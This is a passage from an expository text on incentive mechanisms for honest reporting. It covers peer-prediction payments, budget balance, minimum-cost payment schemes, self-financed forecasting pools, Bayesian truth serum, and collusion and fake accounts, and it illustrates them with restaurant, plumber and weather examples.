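Kosenok and Severinov cite a result by George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite about public goods, which everyone can use once they exist. If people's valuations of the good are unrelated and nobody can be forced to take part, the probability that any self-funded mechanism provides it falls to zero as the group grows. A site would face this problem if it hoped to pay for its raters' effort out of what the guide is worth to them and had to ask them how much they valued it.

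These obstacles to participation all depend on each participant's private information being unrelated to the others'. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that related information removes them, provided that an outsider takes the other side of some bets. In the restaurant example, a diner who reports h wins 15 cents if the reference rater also reports h, and loses 37 cents otherwise. A diner who reports l wins 15 cents if the reference rater also reports l, and loses 13 cents otherwise. After a good meal, the bet on h is fair and the bet on l loses 5 cents on average. After a bad meal, the bet on l is fair and the bet on h loses 9 cents on average. Honest diners therefore break even on average whichever meal they had, and the center can make the expected loss from lying as large as it likes by raising the stakes. In an auction, a seller can use such bets to learn what the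 bidders would pay and keep the entire gain. The bets violate ex post budget balance, because the center has to pay whenever the diners win.

### When everyone can be willing to join

Kosenok and Severinov prove that a group can carry out a decision rule with honest reports, exact budget balance and interim participation if the rule's expected total surplus is not negative and the agents' information meets two conditions.

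The first condition, from Crémer and McLean, is that an agent who lies must not be able to make the other agents' reports look as they would if her report were true. This would fail, for example, if a three-star meal led a diner to beliefs exactly halfway between those that follow two-star and four-star meals. An equal mix of diners who had two-star and four-star meals and all reported three would then be indistinguishable from honest three-star diners. With only two signals, the condition means that the two must lead to different beliefs, as the 71 and 54 percent in the restaurant example do. The other condition, Identifiability, ensures that the center can always find someone who is not under suspicion to receive the fines. Crémer and McLean's condition also holds for nearly all probability distributions, unless one agent has more possible signals than there are combinations of the other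 agents' signals.

The conditions are also necessary, in the sense that if either fails, there are preferences for which no efficient mechanism meets the other requirements. If both hold, the agents can divide the expected surplus in any way. Dividing the surplus is much easier if participation matters only ex ante. D'Aspremont and colleagues show that once the center has any balanced mechanism with an honest equilibrium, fixed side payments can divide the surplus in any proportion.

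The theorem can be checked on three diners. With logarithmic scores, a diner who had a good meal expected to lose about 0.01 in the ring, so interim participation narrowly failed. It holds if the center replaces the logarithmic scores with these:

| Rater's report | Score if the reference rater reports h | Score if the reference rater reports l |
|---|---|---|
| h | +1.65 | −4.07 |
| l | −6.63 | +7.65 |

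These are the two fair bets from above, with the stakes on h multiplied by 11 and those on l by 51. After either meal, an honest diner therefore expects to break even on her own score, and the ratio of 11 to 51 means she also expects to break even on the score she settles. The three payments always sum to zero, and a diner who lies expects to lose 1.01 after a bad meal and 2.51 after a good one.

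This works because reporting is free, so the total surplus is zero. If each of the three diners has to put in a dollar's worth of effort, the surplus is minus three dollars, and the theorem no longer helps. An outsider who gives each diner a dollar brings the surplus back to zero. For n diners whose effort is worth c each, a subsidy of nc is therefore enough as well as necessary, as long as the diners are willing to risk their own money.

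### How large the stakes have to be

Diners may have to risk a lot of their own money, because the logarithmic rule rewards attention only slightly. A diner who ignores her meal can still file a review. Her best guess is h, which earns −0.656 on average, while a diner who pays attention and reports honestly earns −0.632, a difference of 0.024. Attention changes a diner's report only if the meal is bad, which happens 35 percent of the time, and an honest report then earns 0.069 more on average than h.

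Miller and colleagues show that the center can make effort worthwhile by multiplying all scores by more than the cost of the effort divided by this difference. For effort that costs one dollar, the multiplier is about 41.5. Scores then run from −14 to −52 dollars, a range of 37 dollars. If three diners in a ring report h, h and l, the first collects 37.43 dollars, the second pays 25.66 and the third pays 11.77. The standard deviation of a diner's payment is 18 dollars, for effort that costs her one dollar.

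Larger stakes do not persuade a diner to join, either. At this scale, an attentive diner who joins loses effort worth a dollar, one who joins and guesses loses a dollar in expected payments, and one who stays home loses nothing.

The effort of forming an opinion is separate from the effort of reporting it. If a diner noticed her bad meal without trying, the center only needs to pay her for typing up her opinion, and small scores are enough to keep her honest. Large scores are needed for work that a reporter could skip without anyone noticing, such as testing a product or reading a paper closely.

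### Losses, deposits and departures

A site usually has no way to collect 25 dollars from a rater. Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, rule out negative payments because most online forums cannot punish the people who report to them. Economists call this restriction limited liability. A center could meet this restriction by adding 51.54 dollars to every score, so that the worst payment is zero. It would then pay 25.33 dollars for the average review, and no rater would pay in to fund it.

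Miller and colleagues suggest collecting a deposit, or bond, before the reports come in. In the three-diner ring, a deposit of 25.66 dollars covers the largest possible loss, and the center returns it along with the diner's payment. She then never owes anything, so she has no reason to walk out after seeing a bad result. But the deposit does not change what she expects to earn, so she still expects to be a dollar short when she decides whether to join. Entry fees paid by the raters have the same limit, since the money only returns to the people it came from. The center could also threaten to exclude anyone who doesn't pay what she owes, which works if she values taking part in the future. A site that uses points can deduct them without anyone's consent, but points only motivate people who care about them.

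Risk aversion raises the required payment further. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth, a standard model of risk aversion, a diner with 1,000 dollars would want roughly 16 cents to accept a gamble with a standard deviation of 18 dollars. A diner with 100 dollars would want about 1.60 dollars, which is more than the effort itself is worth. Miller and colleagues propose scoring each rater against several reference raters and paying her the average. This reduces the effect of any one reference rater's unusual meal, but it cannot remove the uncertainty about whether the restaurant is good, which affects all the reference raters at once.

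The choice of scoring rule also affects how much payments vary and how large losses can be. Miller and colleagues compare three rules for raters whose observations have normally distributed errors, with each rule scaled to induce the same effort. Payments under the logarithmic rule have about a fifth less variance than under the quadratic and spherical rules. But its possible losses are unlimited, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. The other two rules keep payments within a fixed range.

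Raters also differ in how well they judge. Suppose one diner in the ring of three registers a good meal 75 percent of the time at a type H restaurant and 55 percent at a type L restaurant, compared with 85 and 45 percent for the other two, and the center does not know this. At the payment scale that makes a dollar of effort worthwhile for the others, she loses an average of 63 cents per review, before counting her effort. Paying attention raises her expected score by only 37 cents, so she wouldn't make the effort even if she had to take part.

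If the least precise rater knows that she can expect to lose, she leaves. The payments among those who remain still sum to zero, so the least precise of them now expects to lose and has a reason to leave as well. A balanced mechanism that rewards precision therefore drives out its less precise raters one after another, unless they enjoy taking part or someone pays them to stay. Some sites may want that, but a restaurant guide that needs the opinions of ordinary diners probably does not.

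### The cheapest honest payments

If outside money has to come in and raters cannot lose any of their own, the practical question is how little outside money is enough. *Minimum Payments that Reward Honest Reputation Feedback* (Jurca and Faltings, 2006) replaces scoring rules with a linear program, which finds the lowest cost that satisfies a list of inequalities. The program sets a payment for each combination of a rater's report and a reference report. Honest reporting must pay more than each lie by a margin larger than what the lie would earn elsewhere, the expected payment must cover the cost of reporting, and no payment can be negative.

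In their example, a plumber is good with probability 0.8. A good plumber satisfies 90 percent of customers and a bad one 20 percent. Filing a report costs 1 percent of the plumber's price. A satisfied customer could gain 6 percent of the price by complaining, since a worse reputation might lower the price and leave the plumber with more free time. A dissatisfied customer could gain 2 percent by praising a bad plumber, because that makes better plumbers easier to book.

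| Payment scheme | Expected payment per report, as a share of the plumber's price |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic rule | 22 percent |
| Quadratic rule | 19 percent |
| Spherical rule | 17 percent |
| Linear program | 7 percent |

The cheapest scheme pays 8.6 percent of the price when both customers are satisfied, 10 percent when both are dissatisfied and nothing when they disagree. (The paper assigns the 10 percent to the wrong combination, but the correct one follows from its inequalities.) The scheme therefore rewards agreement, with a larger payment for the rarer kind. Jurca and Faltings also found that scoring rules cost two to three times as much as the cheapest payments in 2,000 randomly generated settings.

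Even when honest reports earn much more than lies, reporters may not make the effort to check. In a similar plumber example from their 2014 paper, matching positive reports earn 1.54 dollars and matching negative reports earn 2.62. After either experience, an honest report earns a dollar more on average than a lie, and the average payment is 1.40 dollars per report. Someone who never checked the work could still expect 1.16 dollars by reporting that it was good. Checking raises her expected payment by only 25 cents, because it changes her report only in the quarter of cases where the work is bad.

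The linear program can account for the cost of looking with one more constraint, that the expected payment from looking must exceed the expected payment from the best guess without looking by at least that cost. In the restaurant example, if looking takes a dollar of effort, the cheapest solution pays $8.75 when both reports are h, $16.25 when both are l, and nothing otherwise.

| Scheme that makes a dollar of effort worthwhile | Outside money per review (dollars) | Most a diner can lose (dollars) |
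|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic scores in a ring of three, plus a dollar for each diner | 1.00 | 24.66 |
| Logarithmic scores, raised until none is negative | 25.33 | 0 |
| Cheapest payments that are never negative | 6.69 | 0 |

Of the 6.69 dollars, one dollar covers the diner's effort, and the center must pay the rest because it cannot fine her. Comparing her report with those of more reference raters would lower the payment. But even if the center could learn the restaurant's true type after she reported, the lowest possible payments would still average 3.50 dollars.

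Jurca and Faltings prove that the minimum budget never rises as the center uses more reference reports. In their simulations, the saving was about 25 percent with two possible signals and 4 percent with eight, and nearly all of it came from the second and third reports. For the plumber, they give costs of 5.5 percent of the price with two reference reports and 5.2 percent with three. These figures are too low, since the cost would be 5.8 percent even if the plumber's type were known. Solving the program again gives 6.0 percent with two reports and 5.9 percent with three.

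The center can save more by making lies less useful. It can hold back a report until others have arrived, then decline to publish it with a probability that depends on how badly it fits them. A liar gains nothing from a report that isn't published. With three additional reports as a filter, and at most a 2 percent chance of discarding a useful review, the plumber payments fall from 7 to about 2 percent of the price. Filtering reduces what the center must pay for honesty, but not the cost of effort.

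The cheapest payments are also fragile. The program lowers them until honesty is barely worthwhile, so a small disagreement with the center about the probabilities can lead a rater to lie. Jurca and Faltings's *Robust Incentive-Compatible Feedback Payments* gives an example in which the center thinks a product is good with probability 0.80 and a customer thinks 0.82. An outside party would give her 5 percent of the product's price for a false report, whether positive or negative. After a bad experience, she expects a total of 8.7 percent of the price from a false positive report and 8.2 percent from an honest one, so she lies. The center can add a safety margin by setting payments that make honesty worthwhile across a range of beliefs. In their simulations, allowing for beliefs up to ten percentage points from the center's own raised the average cost about tenfold, though their method imposes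 somewhat stricter conditions than necessary.

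## Pooled bets on a forecast

The payments in the previous section work only if the center knows how strongly one diner's meal predicts another's. A center that asks about tomorrow's rain doesn't need such knowledge, because it can check the forecasts against the weather. Forecasters can then stake their own money on their forecasts.

Under Kilgour and Gerchak's rule, forecasters fund one another, each receiving her own score minus the average of the others' scores. But the rule makes everyone risk the same amount, and it rewards fake accounts. In a group of three, a forecaster who opens a second account and enters the same forecast in both raises her expected gain by a third.

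### The weighted-score pool

Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, solve both problems by letting each person choose her wager. The center collects a forecast and a wager from everyone, scores each forecast with a strictly proper rule whose values lie between 0 and 1, and returns each wager with a gain or loss added:

net gain = wager × (own score − average score).

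The average counts each score in proportion to the wager behind it.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara wager 10, 20 and 30 dollars and put the chance of rain at 68, 37 and 29 percent. The center scores each forecast with the quadratic rule, 1 − (x − p)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If it rains, their scores to one decimal place are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the average weighted by wager is (9 + 12 + 15)/60 = 0.6.

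| Forecaster | Wager | Stated chance of rain | Score after rain | Score minus average | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 68% | 0.9 | +0.3 | +3 |
| Ben | 20 | 37% | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cara | 30 | 29% | 0.5 | −0.1 | −3 |

If it stays dry, Ann loses 3.0 dollars, Ben gains 0.6 and Cara gains 2.4.

The payments are the same as if every pair of forecasters bet against each other. The stake of each bet is the product of the pair's wagers divided by the total of all wagers, and the worse forecaster pays the better one that stake times the gap between their scores. After rain, Cara pays Ann $2 and Ben $1, and Ben pays Ann $1.

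Ann's own score has a weight of 10/60 in the average, so she keeps five-sixths of that score. Her forecast cannot affect the rest of her payment, so she does best by stating her true belief whatever Ben and Cara say, which makes the mechanism dominant-strategy incentive compatible.

### Seven properties, one formula

Lambert and colleagues list seven properties that a betting pool should have, and prove that the weighted-score pool has them all.

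| Property | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Budget balance | Payouts add up to the wagers after every outcome | The gains of +3, 0 and −3 sum to zero |
| Anonymity | Payments depend on forecasts and wagers, not on who made them | If Ann and Ben swapped bets, they would swap payments |
| Truthfulness | An honest forecast is strictly best, whatever others do | Ann does best by stating 68 percent |
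| Normality | If a new forecast raises one person's expected gain, it raises nobody else's | If Cara's forecast improves, Ann and Ben can expect less |
| Sybilproofness | Splitting a wager among accounts with the same forecast changes nothing | Two accounts of 5 dollars would earn Ann 1.50 each |
| Individual rationality | By her own belief, an honest forecaster never expects a loss | Ann expects to gain 1.1, Ben 0.4 and Cara 0.8 |
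| Monotonicity | A larger wager enlarges an expected gain or loss | With a wager of 20, Ann would gain 5.1 after rain |

Ann's gain grows more slowly than her wager because she can only win money that others have put in. If it rained, she could win at most about 18 dollars, however much she wagered.

If payments change smoothly with the forecasts, only this formula satisfies the first five properties. The proof adds the properties a few at a time.

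1. Truthfulness means that Ann's expected payment is highest when she states her true belief. Normality means that everybody else's expected payment, judged by her belief, is lowest there. A tiny change in her forecast at that point therefore changes nobody's expected payment, whatever Ben has stated.
2. It follows that any interaction between Ann's and Ben's forecasts in someone's payment must average zero under Ann's belief. By the same argument, it must average zero under Ben's. The interaction has one value for rain and another for dry weather, and it can average zero under two different probabilities only if both values are zero. Each payment is therefore a sum of separate scores, one per forecaster.
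3. Anonymity makes these scores the same for everyone when the wagers are equal. Budget balance then requires the others to fund each person's score in equal parts, which gives Kilgour and Gerchak's rule.
4. Sybilproofness extends the result to unequal wagers, because a wager of 30 dollars must earn the same as three wagers of 10 on the same forecast.

The scores have to stay between 0 and 1 because nobody may lose more than her wager.

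*An axiomatic characterization of wagering mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) arrives at the same pool by starting from racetrack betting. In a parimutuel pool, bettors pick an outcome, and the winners divide all the money in proportion to their stakes. The best pick depends on the other bets, so someone who thinks rain is 60 percent likely should bet on dry weather if four-fifths of the money is on rain. If the center multiplies every gain and loss by the share of the money bet on the winning side, her best pick becomes the outcome she thinks is more likely. But she would still place the same bet as someone who thinks rain is 90 percent likely. Bettors can state their probabilities if the center uses a proper score instead of marking each pick right or wrong, and the result is the weighted-score pool.

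The journal version also identifies the quadratic rule as the only one under which a forecast's expected score depends just on its distance from the true probability, so errors of ten points in either direction lower the expected score by the same amount.

### Small stakes

The three forecasters put $60 in the pot but risk only about $6 of it. Ann can lose at most $3.00, Cara $3.10 and Ben nothing. Even against perfectly informed opponents with unlimited money, a forecaster who says 68 percent can lose at most 0.68², or 46 percent, of her wager. Lambert and colleagues prove that nobody can win more than she wagered.

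Winnings and losses shrink further when the score has to cover a wide range of answers. *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, Brown and Shi's course slides on the 2008 paper, gives the example of a basketball score that could lie anywhere from 80 to 140. Two experts miss by 5 points and two casual fans miss by 20, yet the experts score 0.993 and the fans 0.889. If each person wagers 100 dollars, each expert wins about 5 dollars.

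Low stakes also weaken the guarantee of honesty, which assumes that people fix their wagers before they choose their forecasts. Suppose Ann believes the chance is 68 percent and is willing to lose 10 dollars. If she reports 68 percent and wagers 10, she expects to gain 1.08. But she can lose only 46 percent of her wager, so she can safely wager 21.63 and expect to gain 1.96. If she reports 60 percent, she can lose only 36 percent, so she can safely wager 27.78 and expect to gain 2.20, which means her best plan includes a false forecast.

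Lambert and colleagues suggest several changes. The center can toss a coin and, on tails, give a score of 1 to forecasts that favored the actual outcome and 0 to the rest. This keeps all seven properties and puts nearly the whole wager at risk. The center can also use half the group's forecasts to choose a more sensitive score for the other half, but then the pool is no longer normal or sybilproof. Or it can divide the pot in proportion to wager times score, which removes the ceiling on gains but makes honest reporting only approximately the best strategy in large groups.

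### Why no honest pool uses up the gains from betting

Once the pool's terms are set, Ann and Cara still disagree and still have money they are willing to lose. Ann would pay 50 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if it rains, since she values it at 68 cents, and Cara would sell it to her. The pool is therefore not Pareto optimal, meaning that someone can still be made better off, by her own estimate, without making anyone else worse off.

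Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan (2017), in *The Double Clinching Auction for Wagering*, prove that no betting mechanism can be Pareto optimal if it also satisfies weak budget balance, individual rationality and even the weak form of incentive compatibility. This resembles the guitar example in the previous section, where no self-funded mechanism could complete every worthwhile sale.

The parimutuel consensus mechanism, which goes back to Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale in 1959, does use up the gains, but it can reward a false report. It finds a single price for a contract that pays a dollar if it rains. Everyone with a higher forecast spends her whole wager on rain, and everyone with a lower one spends hers on dry weather. With the three forecasters, the price is 37 cents, which is Ben's own forecast, and he spends 7.62 dollars on rain contracts to make the two sides match. He expects to gain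 nothing, because he pays exactly what he thinks the contracts are worth. If he claims to believe 30 percent, the price drops to 30 cents. He then buys 9.5 contracts that he values at 37 cents each, and expects to gain 67 cents.

Freeman and Pennock, in *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism*, show that the parimutuel consensus mechanism is the only one that combines Pareto optimality with individual rationality, budget balance, anonymity, sybilproofness and envy-freeness (nobody would prefer another person's contracts). The incentive to misreport shrinks as the group grows and each forecast has less effect on the price.

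Freeman and colleagues keep the incentive to report honestly and accept a little waste. Their center creates contracts in pairs, one that pays a dollar if it rains and one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Only one contract in each pair pays out, so the center cannot lose money if it sells each pair for at least a dollar. It sells the two kinds in simultaneous auctions, where the price a bidder pays depends on her rivals' demand. The researchers tested the auction on forecasts of 1,643 American football games from an online contest. When everyone wagered the same amount, forecasters risked 97 percent of their wagers, compared with 17 percent in a weighted-score pool. When wagers were very unequal, the figures were 80 and 16 percent.

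### A sure gain from other people's disagreement

With a forecast of 37 percent, Ben cannot lose. Before rounding, he gains 9 cents if it rains and 56 cents if it stays dry. Ann and Cara are like two bookmakers who offer different odds, and Ben, whose forecast lies between theirs, bets with both.

In *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*, Chen, Devanur and colleagues show that under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who states the weighted average of the other forecasts earns the same positive amount whatever the outcome, unless the others all agree. For Ben that average is 38.75 percent, and stating it would earn him 38 cents. Any forecast between 36.5 and 42.3 percent protects him from loss. Honest reporting is still his best choice on average, and he cannot aim for the safe range because he doesn't see the other bets. But the pool pays him for a forecast that falls between those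 of two people who disagree, even if he knows nothing about the weather.

Chen and colleagues remove the sure gain by having the center subtract the score of the other people's average forecast, rather than the average of their scores. Under the quadratic rule, the score of an average forecast is at least as high as the average score of the individual forecasts. Every forecaster is therefore charged at least as much as before, and the center keeps the difference.

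| | Weighted-score pool, rain | Weighted-score pool, dry | Without sure gains, rain | Without sure gains, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +2.99 | −2.98 | +2.98 | −2.99 |
| Ben | +0.09 | +0.56 | −0.29 | +0.18 |
| Cara | −3.08 | +2.42 | −3.40 | +2.10 |
| Center | 0 | 0 | +0.71 | +0.71 |

The center now earns 71 cents from the disagreement, regardless of what the weather turns out to be. The new pool is still sybilproof, and nobody who sticks to her own belief expects to lose by joining.

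Preventing sure gains in this way means giving up exact budget balance and normality. Suppose three people with equal wagers forecast 10, 40 and 70 percent. The middle forecaster neither gains nor loses, because the average of the other two is also 40. If the first person switches to 40, that average becomes 55 and the middle forecaster expects a gain. Under normality, a rival adopting her view could not raise her expected payment. Chen and colleagues show that giving up normality is hard to avoid, because sure gains are possible in any pool that is normal, changes payments continuously with the forecasts and never charges people who all agree.

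### Who would join a zero-sum pool

Based on their own beliefs, Ann, Ben and Cara expect to gain a total of 2.3 dollars from payments that always sum to zero, so they cannot all be right. In 1982 the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved that people who reason carefully about this would not bet at all. Their no-trade theorem assumes that everyone starts from the same prior probabilities, updates by Bayes' rule, and knows that the others do too (and that the others know this, and so on).

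In a simplified version of the argument, each person bets only when, given what she has privately seen, she does not expect to lose. Her expected gain, averaged over everything she might have seen, is then zero or more. Because everyone uses the same prior, these averages must add up to zero, so each of them is zero. This means that nobody ever expects to gain from betting, and the slightest effort or dislike of risk is enough to stop her from betting.

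Another person's willingness to bet is evidence. If Ann has seen dark clouds and Cara, after checking a barometer, is eager to bet against rain, Ann should be a little less confident that it will rain. The individual rationality property in the table does not account for this, because it assumes that people keep their beliefs whatever others do.

Bettors sometimes do not revise their forecasts in response to other people's bets. Chen and colleagues imagine advertising companies betting on whether a visitor to a website will respond to an advertisement, using software that has milliseconds to place a bet and no time to study the other bets. Lambert and colleagues point out that people trade in zero-sum markets because they are overconfident, start from different priors or reason imperfectly. Such disagreement can sustain a pool, but a site that needs careful, well-calibrated reporters would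 be relying on their failure to think about why others want to bet.

Players' enjoyment of betting also helps. The journal version assumes each player gets a fixed pleasure from taking part and can wager any amount between a minimum and a maximum. In its examples, poorly informed players bet the minimum for fun, well-informed players bet the maximum, and money flows from the poorly informed to the well-informed.

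A player can gain by misreporting slightly when other players' bets depend on what they know. Suppose an event has a 50 percent chance. One player knows nothing and bets 1 dollar, while another always knows the outcome and bets 10. A third sometimes learns that the event will not happen, and bets 10 dollars only when she does. The event is therefore less likely when the pot is large. Because the first player's forecast affects her payoff more when the pot is large, she does best by stating 49.4 percent. Lambert and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks toward zero as the number of players grows.

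The remaining option is a subsidy. If the center adds 6 dollars to the pot of 60 and divides the total in the same proportions, every payout rises by a tenth. If it rains, Cara then loses 0.39 dollars instead of 3.08. A small subsidy attracts only people who think they know more than most, and a larger one also attracts less informed people. The center can also enter the pool with its own wager and forecast. On average, it then loses money only to more accurate forecasters, so it pays only for information it didn't have.

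### When no outcome will ever come

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, which asks respondents for their own answers and for predictions of everyone else's, has a version in which they fund one another although no event will settle the question. Write x(k) for the share who chose answer k, and G(k) for the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. A respondent who chose k and predicted shares y(1), y(2) and so on receives

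ln[x(k)/G(k)] + Σ x(j) ln[y(j)/x(j)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers j. The first part is positive when her answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. The second part is a logarithmic score for her prediction, which is zero if the prediction is perfect and negative otherwise.

The payments sum to zero for every set of reports. The first parts of the n respondents' payments add up to n times the sum of x(k) ln[x(k)/G(k)]. The second parts add up to the negative of this amount, because the logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms. If the center gave the second part less weight, it would have to pay the difference.

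The restaurant example shows the incentives. After a good meal a diner predicts that 71 percent of the others had one, and after a bad meal she predicts 54 percent. In a large survey where everyone is honest, the payments depend on the restaurant's type:

| Restaurant | Share of good meals | Payment to a diner who reports h | Payment to a diner who reports l |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type H | 85% | +0.17 | −0.95 |
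| Type L | 45% | −0.45 | +0.37 |

A diner who had a bad meal thinks the restaurant is probably type L. She expects +0.09 if she reports honestly and −0.25 if she lies. A diner who had a good meal expects −0.05 if she reports honestly and −0.43 if she lies. Honesty is the better choice in both cases because a diner's own meal makes her think that meals like hers are more common than the average respondent will predict.

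Goel and colleagues note that the serum, unlike peer prediction, works even if the center doesn't know the probabilities. The respondents must still share a prior, and the survey must be large enough that one answer hardly moves the averages. But the shared prior makes participation a problem again. Diners who have had a good meal expect to lose 0.05, so they would rather not answer, and a site would be left with the complaints.

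Srinivasan, Karger and Chen's self-resolving prediction market instead uses outside money to handle participation. Forecasters report in turn, and the final forecast is used in place of the outcome. Each forecaster's payment depends on how much she improves on the forecast just before hers. Suppose the opening forecast is 50 percent, three forecasters then report 60, 75 and 70 percent, and the market eventually closes at 80. Under the logarithmic rule, with 80 percent as the chance of a yes, the three receive 0.101, 0.085 and −0.019.

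The last few forecasters get a flat fee instead, because a forecaster near the end could sway the final forecast that decides her own pay. Earlier forecasters would find it harder to mislead the final forecaster, who has also seen many later reports. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is strictly best for the scored forecasters if the flat-fee group is large enough and everyone's information is independent given the truth. If everyone repeats the opening forecast, the scored forecasters earn nothing. This is an advantage over the restaurant's peer-prediction scores, under which diners did better by all reporting h than by being honest.

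The operator of the market pays each forecaster the score of their forecast minus the score of the one before it. The intermediate scores cancel, so the total is the score of the last scored forecast minus the score of the opening one, or 0.167 in the example. With an opening forecast of 50 percent, this total can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69, however many people take part. The operator also pays the flat fees. It can therefore cap its cost in advance, but the forecasters do not fund the market themselves. Entry fees that covered the whole cost would make the pool zero-sum, and the no-trade theorem would apply again, since the proof of honesty assumes a shared prior.

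Lehmann considers the name a misnomer, because everyone trades with a market maker and the mechanism is closer to sequential peer prediction. If traders instead bought from one another and the closing price decided the payout, the market would be a bubble with no underlying value. Lehmann knows of one market that settled on its closing prices. Researchers had traders bet on whether scientific findings would replicate, but paid out on the final prices because the replications took far longer than planned. The market's predictions were correct for 75 percent of the replications, but the traders had believed that real results would decide their pay.

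## Collusion and fake accounts among raters who pay one another

When the center scores raters on one another's reports, raters can raise their scores by agreeing beforehand on what to report. In the restaurant example, diners who all report h whatever they ate score 0.29 more per review than honest diners. If the center pays the scores itself, a group of friends can collect that money without tasting anything. Nobody has to enforce the agreement, because it is an uninformative equilibrium, where the reports give no information about the restaurant but no rater gains by changing only her own.

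Exact budget balance removes this profit. The payments in a ring sum to zero whatever the raters report, so a plan that includes everyone cannot make everyone richer, as Miller and colleagues point out. If all diners report h, the penalty each one settles equals her own, so she receives exactly zero, the same as honest diners receive on average.

Universal h is still an equilibrium, because a diner's report does not change the score she settles, and switching to l still costs her 0.28. It also still saves effort. If the center multiplies the scores by about 41.5 to make a dollar's worth of effort worthwhile, each diner is a dollar better off when everyone reports h without paying attention to the food than when everyone reports honestly. She also avoids a gamble, since payments under universal h never vary. If a sponsor gives each diner a dollar to cover her effort, she keeps that too.

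### Two colluders and an honest third

Colluding raters can do better if they leave someone out, because they can take money from that person. Suppose diners 1 and 2 agree to report l regardless of their meals, and diner 3 is honest. In the ring of three, the center scores each diner using the report of the next diner around the circle, and each diner also pays that next diner's score.

1. Diner 2's score only moves money between her and diner 1, so it drops out of the pair's total. The pair receives diner 1's score and pays diner 3's.
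2. Diner 1 reports l and so does her reference rater, diner 2. Diner 1's score is therefore always −0.77.
3. Diner 3 has a good meal 65 percent of the time. She then reports h, her reference rater reports l, and she scores −1.24. Otherwise she reports l and scores −0.77. Her average is −1.08.
4. The pair's expected total is −0.77 − (−1.08) = 0.31.

When payments are scaled to cover a dollar of effort, this comes to about 13 dollars, all paid by diner 3. The pair breaks even when diner 3 has a bad meal and wins almost 20 dollars when she has a good one.

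Diner 2 gains 0.40 and diner 1 loses 0.09, so diner 2 has to share the gain with diner 1. They can avoid this if diner 1 always reports l and diner 2 always reports h. Diner 1's score is then −0.62, and the pair gains 0.45, or about 19 dollars. Diner 1 gains 0.03 and diner 2 gains 0.42, while diner 3 loses no matter what she reports. Eating at the restaurant would not give the colluders any information that improves this plan.

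Miller and colleagues were unsure whether some raters could profit at the expense of the rest. A rater gains from knowing what her reference rater will report, but they suspected that the reference rater might lose as much when the center scored her against an honest rater. In the ring of three, the pair loses nothing overall from this, because the other colluder pays the reference rater's score and so gains whatever she loses.

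### Fake accounts and hidden seats

One person with two accounts can do the same thing without having to trust a partner or divide the proceeds. She doesn't need to visit the restaurant either.

A longer ring does not prevent this collusion if people know where they will sit. Two colluders can sit on either side of an honest diner. One always reports l, which lowers the honest diner's score because the center bases it on that report. The other settles that score and collects the penalty. In a ring of five or more, the two gain 0.40 in total, whatever the ring's length. In a ring of four, they can do this to both honest diners at once and gain 0.80.

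Miller and colleagues suggest that the center choose reference raters at random after the reports are in, which defeats plans that depend on the raters' order. In the ring of three, the plan that earns 0.45 in one order loses 0.80 in the other. Order doesn't matter to two colluders who both report l, but their advantage shrinks as honest raters join, because the center then rarely places them where their reports do damage.

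| Raters in the ring | Pair's gain if it knows the seats | Pair's gain if seats are random and both always report l | Gain if seats are random and one person files her honest review twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.40 | −0.04 | 0.015 |

The values in the last column are never negative. If a person eats once and files her honest opinion from two accounts, there is a small chance that the center will score one account against the other, and the two always agree. In a ring of ten accounts, this brings her 1.31 dollars at the scale above, enough to compensate her for the effort of paying attention. The gain grows faster than the number of accounts she holds. With seven of the ten, she would collect about 10 dollars from the three honest diners.

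Requiring proof of purchase makes fake accounts expensive. Someone who had to buy a 30-dollar dinner for each of seven accounts would spend 210 dollars to win 10. The requirement does little to stop friends who have all eaten there anyway, or an owner who buys his own dinners and gets the money back as revenue.

*Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han, Tao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of a mechanism's robustness to colluders who do not share their signals. The measure is the largest k such that no group of k or fewer raters can agree on a plan, before seeing their signals, that makes some members better off and none worse off. The paper studies peer prediction funded by outside money, in which each rater's score is an average over everyone else's reports. In one example with 100 raters, a group of 27 who always report h would earn less than they would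 by reporting honestly, but a group of 28 would earn more.

The restaurant is easier to exploit. When outside money funds the payments to 100 diners, nine who always report h come out ahead. In a balanced ring of 100 with random seats, it takes 13 who always report l. Han and colleagues exclude groups that pool their signals, noting that honesty fails even for small groups when they do, as the twice-filed review illustrates. A site can make pooling harder by requiring a report within, say, 30 seconds of showing someone the task, but that suits image labeling better than restaurant reviews.

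### What exact balance rules out

No arrangement of who pays whom eliminates collusion altogether. If the raters in any exactly balanced mechanism split into two groups whose members share their winnings, whatever one group gains, the other loses. The groups are then like two raters who pay each other, and no balanced payment can make honesty strictly best for both.

If honesty is strictly best for one rater when everybody else is honest, the others can profit by ignoring their meals and jointly inventing reports with the same frequencies and pattern of agreement as honest ones. The honest rater's report is then unrelated to theirs, just as if she had guessed while they told the truth. The payments are meant to make guessing lose money, so she loses money and the others collect it. In the ring of three, a pair gains only 0.03 this way, but its two reports look exactly like those of honest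 diners. Miller and colleagues suggest searching for suspicious rating patterns, but to find one here, the center would have to compare the pair's reports with those of outsiders over many restaurants.

The same reasoning applies when the group is split into two halves. If honesty is strictly best for one half acting together, the other half can gain by inventing its reports. An exactly balanced mechanism therefore cannot strictly deter every coalition of up to half the raters (rounded up) if coalition members can share money.

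### Buying resistance with outside money

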